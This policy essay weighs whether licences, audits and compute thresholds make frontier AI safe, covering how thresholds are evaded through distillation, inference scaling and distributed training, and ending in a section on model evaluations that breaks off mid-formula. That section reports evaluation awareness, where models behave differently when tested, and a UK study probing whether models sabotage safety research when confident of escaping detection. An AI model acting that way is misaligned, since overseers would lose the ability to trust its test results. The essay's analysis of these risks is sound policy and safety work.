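# Are licensing, audits and compute rules enough to make frontier AI safe?

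## What would it mean for these rules to be sufficient?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The companies that train them, called frontier developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Regulators worry that a model might cause large harms, such as by helping an untrained person make a biological weapon, carrying out serious cyberattacks, or acting in ways that its developer can no longer stop. Governments, companies and researchers have proposed many rules to prevent such harms. Their proposals often include licences, audits, and rules that apply once a developer uses a certain amount of computing power.

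People often argue about whether licensing, audits and compute rules are enough without agreeing on what "enough" means. Some mean a guarantee that the harm never happens. Others would accept making it rare, or just rarer than it would be with no rules. A person can consistently support licensing and still expect a licensed model to cause a catastrophe, so "enough" needs a definition before evidence can help settle the question.

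### The three instruments

A licence is official permission that a company must obtain before it trains, uses or releases a model. Drug approval works in a similar way, since a manufacturer may not sell a medicine until a regulator has examined the test results and agreed. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) draws this comparison for a licence to release a model. It also considers licences to develop one, which have fewer precedents. Two come from the United States, where an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before its test flights, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and accept inspections. The reason for requiring a licence so early is that a model can do damage before its release. Thieves can steal it, and the developer's own staff may already be using it (internal deployment).

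An audit is a structured check against a stated standard, done by someone outside the team responsible and ending in a report. In a financial audit, an outside firm checks a company's accounts against accounting rules. By giving a clean opinion, the firm tells investors that the accounts follow those rules, though the business may still be a bad one. An AI auditor might examine the model itself, the developer's risk assessment, or whether the developer kept to its safety framework, the published document on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Anderljung and colleagues wanted auditors to have expertise, real access to the model and enough time, partly because a shallow audit can produce "false assurance".

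A compute rule is a duty or limit triggered by the amount of computation, or by possession of the chips that supply it. Computation is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly a single multiplication or addition. The rule uses computation as a measurable proxy for danger, much as governments can control sales of ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that is also a bomb ingredient, because they can't observe who intends to build a bomb. Computation tends to rise with a model's capabilities, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. But a large training run need not produce anything dangerous, just as most fertiliser is used for farming. Often a compute rule only determines who has to get a licence or undergo an audit.

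In the United States, licensing of frontier models is still a proposal. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) describes a bill that would require government authorisation to develop the most advanced models and approval to deploy them. The current administration has ruled out mandatory licensing before release through an executive order, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Audits are part of a bipartisan bill summarised in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), and of a voluntary accord reported in the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026).

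Laws with compute triggers are the furthest along. The Hoover Institution (2026) counts the EU's AI Act and the California and New York laws on frontier developers as already adopted. It says New York's law is in effect during 2026, but *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, April 2026) gives a start date of 1 January 2027.

| Measure | Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Source |
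|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Compute rule | Enacted in 2024 | Hoover Institution |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) | Compute rule with transparency duties | In effect | Hoover Institution |
| New York's RAISE Act | Compute rule with transparency duties | Enacted, effective 1 January 2027 | Mondaq |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Audit | Signed in September, voluntary | Associated Press |
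| FRONTIER Act | Audit, with emergency powers | Bill before Congress | Crowell & Moring |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Licence with a compute trigger, plus a ban | In committee | The Standard |
| Executive Order 14409 | Rules out mandatory licences before release | Issued | The Standard |
| Tighter limits on AI chip exports | Compute rule | Possible before the new Congress sits | Crowell & Moring |

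### Necessary, sufficient, or neither

A necessary condition is one the result cannot occur without. Oxygen, for example, is necessary for an ordinary house fire. A sufficient condition is one that ensures the result. Removing all the oxygen from a room is sufficient to put out an ordinary fire in it. A condition can easily meet one definition and not the other, since oxygen alone does not start a fire and there are other ways to put one out.

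Most safety measures are neither. Take some invented numbers. Suppose that of 1,000 models, 100 would go on to cause a disaster if nobody audited them, and 60 would do so if auditors examined every one. The audits are plainly not sufficient, because 60 disasters still happen. They are not necessary either, because 900 of the models would have done no harm without them. And yet they prevent 40 disasters. An instrument contributes to safety whenever

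P(harm with the rule) < P(harm without the rule),

with everything else held equal, and this can be true when neither probability is anywhere near zero. So a critic who proves that audits are insufficient has shown only that the left-hand side is above zero. A defender who proves that audits help has shown only that it is below the right-hand side. They can both be correct, and often are.

*How valuable are weak AI safety regulations*, a 2026 essay, treats such regulations as useful but insufficient. It rates compulsory evaluations (tests of what a model can do or tends to do) as one of the better light-touch options for governments, but adds that testing a model is no substitute for working out how to make it safe. It says compulsory safety frameworks make companies "marginally safer", a minor win because most frontier developers already publish one.

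Some measures help by themselves, while others do nothing until something else is in place. *Causes and Conditions*, a 1965 paper by the philosopher J. L. Mackie, offers a useful way to think about the second kind. Its example is a short circuit that burned down a house. The short circuit was not sufficient for the fire, which also needed flammable material nearby and no working sprinkler. It was not necessary either, since an overturned stove could also have burned the house down. But it was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that together were sufficient. Mackie called this an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient.

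An audit fits the description well. Suppose an auditor finds that a model gives real help with making a pathogen, and the finding reaches an official with the power to block the model. The official blocks it before anyone outside the audit can use it, the developer obeys, and no copy has leaked. Together, these conditions prevent the model from causing that harm. The official would have no reason to act without the audit, and the audit would have no effect if the official couldn't block the model. But this set of conditions isn't necessary, because the developer might have noticed the problem and withheld the model unprompted.

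The value of an audit therefore depends on whether anyone has the power to act on it. A country could require thorough audits, give nobody that power, see no improvement, and wrongly conclude that auditing doesn't work. Enforcement also depends on audits because, as Anderljung and colleagues observed, every enforcement measure needs adequate information. A regulator with strong powers and no auditors is in an equally poor position. The FRONTIER Act would provide both independent audits and a power to suspend a model's development or use.

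### Sufficient for what?

"Sufficient for safety" is an incomplete phrase, a bit like "tall enough". It has at least four blanks to fill in.

Whether these rules are sufficient depends on which harm they are meant to prevent and what probability of that harm is acceptable. A rule that stops strangers from misusing a model through a public website may do nothing about a model that acts against its own developer inside the company. If the acceptable probability is zero, no rule for any technology has ever been sufficient, including drug approval. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of AI risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do, and rejects the picture of it as a roll of the dice with fixed odds. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes him as saying that nobody can reduce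 risks "to precisely zero", though the right choices can make them very small. A regulator would have to specify how small as a number.

Whether a level of risk is acceptable depends on the period it covers. A 1% chance of catastrophe per year, which sounds tolerable to some people, comes to nearly 10% over a decade and 26% over thirty years if it stays constant and the years are independent. Risk also accumulates across models, so a risk that looks acceptable for one release may not be acceptable when repeated across fifty.

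The same package of rules could be sufficient under one set of background assumptions and hopeless under another, yet people tend to state these assumptions least clearly. Anderljung and colleagues were unusually open about theirs. Their scheme relies partly on frontier training remaining so expensive that only a handful of companies can do it, and they said that a world with millions of capable developers might call for a very different approach. They also worried that companies might move to countries with looser rules, and that future models might help attackers more than defenders.

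Filling in all four blanks gives a claim specific enough for an opponent to see which parts to dispute. One such claim is "Until 2030, these rules will keep the annual chance of an AI-assisted attack that kills more than a thousand people below one in ten thousand, provided that frontier training still needs thousands of specialised chips and nobody steals a model." Nobody currently has the evidence to establish this claim.

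### Following the rules and being safe

Compliance means meeting a rule's requirements. The safety outcome is the result the rule is meant to achieve, which is that the harm doesn't happen or is acceptably unlikely. Either is possible without the other. A driver who keeps to the speed limit can still hit a pedestrian, and a driver who ignores it usually gets home without hitting anyone.

Residual risk is the probability of harm that remains when every rule has been followed. It is the quantity to ask about when someone proposes to solve a problem through stricter enforcement. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 95% of developers comply, that a compliant developer has a 1% chance of causing the harm, and that a non-compliant one has a 10% chance. The average chance per developer is then

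0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%.

Perfect enforcement would bring this down only to 1%. Roughly two thirds of the expected harm in this example comes from companies that broke no rule, and only a better standard can reduce it.

Setting the standard is the difficult part of regulating frontier AI. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that a regulator could have standard-setting bodies, reporting duties and enforcement powers and still lack the main thing, an account of what developers must do to make their models safe. They proposed an initial standard under which developers would assess each model for dangerous capabilities and for how reliably it can be controlled, bring in outside experts, use the results to decide whether and how to deploy it, and keep monitoring it afterwards. They expected these steps to reduce risk meaningfully, but wrote that evaluation methods were at an early stage.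 A licence that certifies compliance with an immature standard leaves a high residual risk, however strictly the regulator applies it. The problem is worse where a company writes much of the standard itself, as California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice allow.

The law can take account of this gap. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei's proposal would leave companies liable in tort (open to lawsuits for the damage they cause) even when they had met every new requirement. Keeping that liability only makes sense if a company can meet all the requirements and still cause damage.

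### The chain behind a single rule

For example, a rule might require developers to test large models for dangerous capabilities and let a regulator block the ones that fail. Five things have to go right for that rule to prevent the harm it targets.

1. **The rule covers the dangerous system.** If the law applies above a compute threshold, the model has to be above it. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation, so a fixed line misses more over time. Coverage of companies matters as well: InfoCom reports Amodei's view that a single company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk.
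2. **Someone detects the danger.** This depends on the tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it (evaluation awareness).
3. **The finding reaches someone with authority.** An employee may know about a problem that the regulator never hears of, which is why Anderljung and colleagues wanted protection for whistleblowers as well as reporting duties.
4. **That person acts in time.** A fine comes after the event. A licence changes the default, because a model without permission stays unreleased, and a slow regulator then causes a delay instead of a disaster. This advantage disappears if the harm happens during training or internal deployment and the licence covers only release.
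5. **The action works.** A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. It cannot recall one whose weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are already on other people's computers.

If each of the five steps has a 90% chance of success, given that the steps before it succeeded, the chance that all five succeed is about 59% (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). The rule would therefore fail about four times in ten, even though each step looks quite reliable.

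The 90% is only an illustration, and no one has measured the real figures, but the example shows how much the result depends on every step. Making one step perfect raises the chance that all five work to only 66%. If one step drops to 50% while the other four stay at 90%, that chance falls to 33%, and even with the other four perfect it could not exceed 50%. For all five to work 90% of the time, each would have to work about 98% of the time.

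The word "conditional" also matters. If we knew only that each step succeeded 90% of the time overall, the chance of all five succeeding could be anywhere from 50%, if every failure fell on a different model, to 90%, if all five steps failed on the same models.

Even if the rule misses 41% of dangerous models, fewer than 41% may cause a catastrophe. Some may never reach anyone who wants to misuse them, and other safeguards may catch others. Suppose that 10% of some class of models would cause the harm if nobody intervened, and that the chain is equally reliable for all of those. The rule would cut the figure to about 4%, which is well short of sufficient but would still prevent more than half of the harm.

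The arithmetic can overstate the rule's value because it treats a broken chain as equivalent to having no rule, and a broken chain can be worse than that. If a model passes an inadequate test, and the developer releases it more widely or customers trust it with more because it passed, the rule has added risk. Anderljung and colleagues feared that shallow audits would create this kind of false assurance.

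### The dispute over *Frontier AI Regulation*

Much of today's argument already appeared in the reaction to that 2023 paper. Its 24 listed authors included people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and policy institutes, though being listed did not mean endorsing every claim. The paper argued for special rules because dangerous capabilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is widely used, and models can spread quickly through theft or open release. It recommended processes for setting safety standards, ways for regulators to see what developers are doing, and mechanisms to secure compliance, from voluntary certification to licensing.

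The group did not claim that this would be sufficient. Their stated aim was to reduce the likelihood and severity of harm, and they described frontier regulation as one part of a broader set of policies. They thought licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches looked inadequate, and that it might be too heavy a burden for the models of the day. A later article for Lawfare argued that the chance of the next generation of models having dangerous capabilities was high enough to justify targeted rules.

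*Frontier AI Regulation* suggested publicly naming companies that broke the rules, fining them, and, in particularly egregious cases, shutting them out of the market. Its example of an egregious case was a company that repeatedly released harmful models despite explicit instructions from a regulator. A LessWrong commentary of the same title called this part of the proposal "overdeterminedly insufficient for safety". The critic replied that even one such violation might kill everyone, so the system must prevent it, which would take government auditors who check compliance during training and can stop a run that breaks the rules. This objection concerns the fourth step of the chain, because a penalty imposed after irreversible harm comes too late.

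The critic was glad the paper existed, but mostly found it unambitious. Two of its authors replied, each speaking only for himself. Justin Bullock agreed that the proposals were unambitious, but said the goal had been to find steps that a very mixed group could agree on. He disputed the demand for zero violations, saying he knew of no way to achieve perfect compliance and did not think current or very near-term models required it. The critic conceded that perfect compliance is hard but still thought the passage aimed too low.

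Markus Anderljung, the first-named author, went further towards the critic's position. He thought that governments would need something like licences or pre-approval for deployment, and ideally for training particularly risky models too. Compute rules would support this, for example by having cloud providers check that customers who buy large amounts of computation have the relevant licence. He wrote that "the more intense versions of what's proposed in the paper" were needed. He gave two reasons why the paper was milder. Papers with many co-authors on a contentious subject tend to end up with weaker recommendations, and loud calls for onerous rules from inside the industry can backfire because people suspect the motives. He was also unsure about legislating while the requirements were so immature.

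Nobody in the exchange defended the paper's proposals as sufficient to prevent an AI catastrophe. The critic and Bullock differed over how to fill in the blanks. The critic had extinction in mind and would accept almost no probability of it. Bullock was talking about the models of 2023 and their immediate successors, and he wanted a regulatory process in place before more dangerous ones arrived. His answer therefore applied only for a limited time, and it is much harder to give in late 2026, after what Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown...* (2026) describes as a rash of cases in which advanced models broke their developers' safeguards.

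*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, a 2023 fast.ai essay, objects from the opposite side. Anderljung and colleagues had written that government involvement was needed to "ensure" that frontier models serve the public interest, and the essay questions whether anyone can ensure this and what harm trying might do. It argues that nobody will truly understand the effects of advanced AI before it exists, so a hasty rule may do more harm than the problem it is meant to solve. The argument has some force even for readers who take the dangers seriously. Anderljung and colleagues themselves warned that their scheme could concentrate power in the licensed companies, let industry capture its regulator, or burden research that makes models safer. If those effects were large enough, the rules would fail even the modest test of lowering the risk.

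By the end of November 2026, Amodei, the head of a frontier developer, had proposed something close to Anderljung's "more intense versions". He called for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed third parties, and for a power to block training or deployment when a model's capabilities outrun its safeguards. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, quoted by Common Dreams, soon argued that judging models case by case is bound to fail, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model may become. They said companies would carry on as before, "but now with a stamp of approval". The LessWrong critic had wanted someone with the power to stop a dangerous training run. Westover and Sheffield doubt that this person would know which run to stop. If they are right, adding powers at the fourth step does little good until the second step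 works.

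## Do compute thresholds catch the dangerous systems?

Before anyone can test or block a model, a rule has to apply to it. Under the EU's AI Act and the American state laws on frontier developers, whether a rule applies depends mainly on how many operations went into training the model.

### Why lawmakers chose computation

Computation is easier to govern than data or algorithms, as Ansari explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A large training run needs buildings and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. It also needs advanced chips, which few manufacturers can make, so governments can restrict who gets them. The amount of computation can also be expressed as a number, which a statute can specify.

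The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires officials who review its definitions each year to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. A compute threshold does well on the first two criteria, while a capability test does badly on the first because there is no model to test before training.

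EU law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training uses more than 10^25 FLOP, as the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* sets out. The provider then has to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. But the provider can contest the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities pose no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it finds equivalent capabilities or impact.

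California, New York and Illinois all set their compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European figure. Mondaq reports that Illinois joined the other two in July 2026. All three states impose their heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to JD Supra, the first version of New York's RAISE Act instead covered models that cost over $100 million in compute to train. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the switch to California's revenue test.

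A developer that crosses one of these thresholds takes on duties but may keep training, whereas a cap would forbid the training. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, discusses one proposed cap, an international ban on training above 10^24 FLOP. Export controls apply earlier, to the sale of chips, whatever the buyer plans to train. Setting the level too low is a smaller mistake for a trigger, which would make some companies write reports about harmless models, than for a cap, which would prevent those models from being built.

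### Estimating a training run

Before training, a developer can estimate the computation with the standard formula

C = 6 × N × D,

where C is the computation, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 covers roughly two operations per parameter to process each token, and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives

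6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

The model would be well above the European threshold and at about a third of the American one. It closely resembles the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The example model would need about 42 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP.

The formula doesn't account for what the data is about. A model trained mostly on virology papers gets the same count as one trained on cookbooks. The Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI tried to address this by setting a much lower reporting threshold, 10^23 FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Another executive order revoked it in January 2025.

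The American threshold may also be too high to cover some well-known models. Rahman cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of 2025, took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If that's right, GPT-5 isn't a "frontier model" under any of the three state laws. OpenAI would still count as a frontier developer if it had trained another model above the threshold, but California encourages, and doesn't require, developers to report safety incidents involving models below it.

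### The same capability gets cheaper

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less computation. Rahman uses a rate of three-fold a year for pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge body of text. If the yearly gain is g, the time until a capability needs only a tenth of the computation is

t = ln 10 / ln g.

If efficiency triples each year, a task that once took 10^26 FLOP takes 10^25 after about 2.1 years. At the higher estimates of six-fold and 60-fold a year, the same drop takes 1.3 years and about seven months, respectively.

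Those rates are far apart, and the higher ones are especially contested. The estimates differ partly in what they count. Better data, training on another model's answers, and refinements after pre-training all reduce the computation needed for a given result, so including them produces a faster rate. The rate also depends on whether the estimate follows the leading companies or the ones catching up with them.

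Comparing two models gives a rough check on the lowest figure. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released 21 months later, took 3.3 × 10^24 by its developer's account and matched or beat the original GPT-4 on most standard tests. That is a 6.4-fold reduction in compute, or a little under three-fold a year. This evidence is thin because GPT-4's figure is an outside estimate, but it shows how a model can reach GPT-4's level at a third of the European threshold.

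Meanwhile, the leading companies have been using more compute. According to Mondaq, only a handful of models exceed 10^26 FLOP now, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Over time, a fixed threshold therefore covers more models that are no longer near the frontier, while missing models trained with less compute that can do what frontier models did when the law was written.

### Computation spent after training

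A model can also improve its answers by using more computation during inference, which is when it runs, for instance by reasoning at length or making many attempts at a problem. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that this could "break" the whole approach of training-compute thresholds.

Ord's argument rests on a rule of thumb about orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Each extra factor of ten in inference improves performance about as much as 0.7 of a factor of ten in pre-training. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP and then runs it with 10,000 times the usual inference computation, which is four factors of ten. Its effective level is

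24 + (0.7 × 4) = 26.8,

so it performs roughly like a model trained with 10^27 FLOP. It would be far below both legal lines and perform like something well above them. The research that Ord draws on puts the exchange rate anywhere from 0.5 to 1, which gives a range from 10^26 to 10^28.

The rule can't hold for every task or every amount of inference. Extra reasoning helps most where someone can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Ord also warns that many techniques reach a plateau, after which more computation adds nothing. But companies were quickly raising those plateaus. OpenAI had shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much computation as its smallest reasoning model did.

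Ord's essay also considered whether pre-training had stopped growing at about GPT-4's scale. Models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP now exist, which counts against that, but the argument about thresholds still holds because it requires only that inference can substitute for some training.

The extra computation needed for each answer limits the danger to some extent. If each answer takes 100 times as much computation, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies of the model. A small model with a huge inference budget might therefore be useful to one well-funded group but not to a million ordinary users. This makes widespread petty misuse less of a concern, but it offers much less reassurance about a harm that needs only one success.

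Counting inference toward the legal threshold would be awkward, because the developer doesn't know during training how much computation customers will later use, and the same model could be below the threshold for one customer and above it for another. Ord suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to use long reasoning. Most leading models now get such training, so in practice this would come close to lowering the threshold to 10^24 FLOP for everyone.

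### Distillation and fine-tuning

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model can pick up much of the larger one's ability without repeating the computation that produced it. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens takes only 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, however capable the larger model is.

New York's law originally covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million. Legislators then repealed that article, as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* records, and adopted a definition modelled on California's, which has no distillation clause. The EU counts somewhat more computation. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* includes the computation used to generate synthetic training data, so the computation a teacher model uses to produce examples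 should count towards the student model's total. The recital doesn't mention the computation used to train the teacher.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data. Both the EU and California add its compute to the model's total, which prevents a developer from staying under the threshold by training in stages. But a small amount of fine-tuning can add specialist knowledge or stop a model from refusing dangerous requests. Fine-tuning the 400-billion-parameter model above on a billion tokens would take 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, one fifteen-thousandth of its original training compute and too small a change for a threshold to detect. California's unsuccessful 2024 bill had a separate threshold for fine-tuning, but the California Assembly's *SB 1047* analysis gives it as 3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than 10,000 times the compute used in this example.

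### Training spread over many small sites

Developers can lawfully use all the methods above, and often do so just to save money. But if a developer splits a training run across small sites to escape notice, the operations still count towards every threshold. Concealing them is illegal, and regulators would have to detect the concealment.

Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, built a simulator to test whether this could work. It models a well-funded developer whose sites are each too small to require registration under the strictest proposal in the literature. The sites communicate over ordinary internet connections, and training may last up to about two years. Each site, or group of sites, trains its own copy of the model for a while, then exchanges compressed updates with the others.

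This wastes a lot of computation. The copies drift apart between updates, compression loses information, and small sites can't hold a very large model. Rahman estimated each loss from published experiments and multiplied them together:

quality-adjusted compute = operations performed × distribution efficiency × model-size adjustment.

The result is the amount of well-planned training at a single site that would produce an equally good model. The "threshold" column below accounts for the losses from distributing the training, but not for the unsuitable model size.

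| Threshold reached | Rule or proposal with that threshold | Hardware cost | Quality-adjusted compute |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 10^24 FLOP | Proposed international ban | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 FLOP | California's SB 53 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

For $3.8 billion, the developer gets a model about as good as 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP would normally produce, which is Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute. Rahman thinks the adjustment is somewhat harsh, because developers often choose a smaller model to make it cheaper to run.

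The simulation also goes far beyond what anyone has tried. Its main efficiency figures come from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies. The largest published run using this family of methods took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a two-hundredth of California's threshold. The simulation also assumes that the developer has enough good data. Rahman considers the finding that hidden runs could cross the thresholds robust, but the exact numbers at the top of the range very uncertain.

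Spending $31 million would not by itself free a developer from the EU's rules. A company that sells a model in Europe reveals that the model exists, and the Commission can then investigate its capabilities. The developer in the simulation also has to keep the model secret or lie about its origin. Rahman says the extra cost is unattractive at present, and a reporting duty gives developers little reason to pay it. A ban would give them a much stronger reason, so the result is more worrying for compute caps than for the triggers now in law.

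Rahman recommends tracking chips, limiting how much unregistered computing power and memory anyone may keep, and backing this up with inspections, whistleblower programmes and ordinary intelligence work. Chip tracking suits the problem well because a distributed training run is inefficient and so needs more chips.

### Checking the count

A compute threshold depends on the developer to report how much training compute it used. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the UK had no independent technical way to confirm those reports or to find training runs that a company had left out.

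The hardware survey rates 20 possible mechanisms by readiness. Cloud companies already keep billing records that show how many chips each customer used and for how long. Electricity data can reveal a large computing site, though not whether it's training an AI model or simulating the climate. Researchers have built software that recognises AI training with 95% accuracy from patterns of activity, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers trying to disguise their work.

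The most direct solution is a meter on the chip. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for this kind of activity, but they are meant for finding faults and aren't secure against tampering. One estimate in the survey is that a proper meter would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to get into enough chips. Work that began in January 2027 would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. If training kept getting three times more efficient each year, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP in January 2027 would take about 2.4 × 10^23 by mid-2032. The threshold could therefore be out of date even if the meters were accurate.

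Chip export controls have a similar weakness. They rely on knowing who uses a chip after its sale, whether a buyer has passed it on through a third country, and whether a restricted customer is renting equivalent computing power from a cloud company. According to Ansari, the controls provide no way to find this out.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a companion survey, looks at 20 ways to monitor or control models when they run. Fifteen use technology that a major provider already has in production, but this rating covers only the underlying technology. None of the 20 would be adequate against a state running the model itself, and fine-tuning can remove protections built into a model. The ratings are largely one author's judgement. A second person checked seven of them and agreed exactly on five.

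### Repairing or replacing the threshold

*Beyond Training* concludes that compute thresholds are useful for a first screening and calls them "necessary" but "not sufficient". There is strong evidence that they are not sufficient, but calling them necessary goes too far if it means that regulation couldn't work without them, since a regulator could instead select models by capability or companies by size.

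Compute thresholds are still most defensible as a screening tool. It is acceptable for a simple first test to raise many false alarms if a better test follows. In hospital screening, for example, most people with a positive first result turn out to be healthy. This defence is weaker for dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody examines them unless another rule requires it. A lower threshold misses fewer of these models but covers more harmless ones, which is tolerable if the duties are light but burdensome if every covered model needs a licence.

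Compute thresholds go out of date, and the usual remedy is to update them regularly. The Commission can amend the EU threshold, and a California agency must recommend any changes to its definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It's less clear whether thresholds should go up or down. A group of researchers cited in Ansari's hardware survey wants the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26 FLOP, which would keep the rules focused on the frontier. But to keep covering the capabilities that take 10^26 FLOP today, a regulator would have to lower the threshold to about 1.1 × 10^25 within two years, assuming the compute needed falls three-fold each year.

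The EU defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so an older model can drop out of the category when a better one appears, even though it is no less able to help someone make a pathogen. Defences may have improved in the meantime, but a regulator would need to check that before raising the threshold.

A capability trigger avoids the problem because it is based on what the model can do. The EU has one alongside its compute threshold, and its criteria for designating a model include the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. According to Mondaq, a recent US federal order sets no compute figure for its voluntary scheme and lets the director of the National Security Agency choose the models. A capability trigger could catch a distilled model or one with a large inference budget, but only if someone suspects the model and has a test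 good enough to confirm the suspicion.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating the company instead. The rules would apply to a developer once its yearly spending on AI research, or on computation, passed some amount. The paper compares this with banking and insurance, where products change quickly and regulators supervise the firm as a whole. It estimates that five to ten American companies are at the frontier, few enough for a regulator to know them all.

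Under this approach, a large company couldn't escape its duties by distilling a model or moving computation from training to inference. The rules could also cover risks that have little to do with any one model's size, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems or the theft of valuable algorithms. The state laws only partly adopt it, because their revenue test applies only to developers that have crossed the compute threshold. A company with $10 billion in revenue that trained only models below 10^26 FLOP would have no duties under them. A company that had raised billions from investors but sold nothing could train a huge model and avoid the heaviest duties. A test based on spending would cover both companies.

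Regulating only a few large companies would not catch a small one that builds something dangerous cheaply. California's legislators acknowledged this possibility in SB 53, with a finding that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't claim that their approach should replace all others, and a few large companies are probably the right place for a regulator to begin. But if capabilities keep getting cheaper, those companies will be a shrinking share of the developers who can build a dangerous model.

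The threshold is most useful as an early warning. New capabilities have usually appeared first in models that took a great deal of computation, and a compute rule lets a regulator identify their developers before training begins. If efficiency improves three-fold a year, the regulator then has about two years before the same capability takes a tenth as much computation. It can use that time to learn what the danger is and prepare for less visible developers to have the capability. At 60-fold a year, it would have only about seven months. At either rate, someone still has to examine a particular model to find out whether it is dangerous, because the count of operations doesn't show that.

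## Can tests show that a model is safe?

Licensing officials and auditors would rely heavily on evaluations to examine a model, as developers already do. O'Brien notes in *Evaluation Awareness* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use test results to inform decisions about releases and safeguards. If the tests can't support a conclusion, neither can a licence or audit report that relies on them.

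### Showing that a model can, and that it never will

Capability tests measure what a model can do, such as finding a security flaw in a program, while tendency tests measure what it does when it could act in several ways, such as whether it reports its own mistake or hides it. Similarly, a driving examiner can see that a learner is able to stop at a red light, but not whether he will stop at every red light in the years after the test.

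A single success proves that a model can do a task, but a failure may only mean that the testers didn't find the right way to get the model to do it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, therefore treat test results as lower bounds on capability. They give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that exploited only 5% of one class of software flaws in a standard test. Other researchers then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. A regulator who had seen only the first result would have thought the model nearly useless for this kind of attack.

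Testers have an easier job with misuse, because they only need to get more out of the model than an attacker could. They can use a version without safety training, or train the model for the dangerous task. If they still can't get it to do the task, an amateur with the public version probably can't either. This reasoning is much weaker against a government with its own experts, or after someone has stolen the model. It also doesn't cover a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no tester drew out.

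To show that a model will never do something, testers would have to anticipate every situation it might meet. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a careful evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The institute simulated work inside an AI company and gave four models research tasks that offered chances to sabotage safety research. An automated grader flagged some runs as sabotage, but people who reviewed a sample of these found only false alarms. The team found no sabotage by any of the four models, though it warned that it might miss a model that sabotaged research only when very confident of escaping detection.

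### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of its uses, and testers run n independent trials. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

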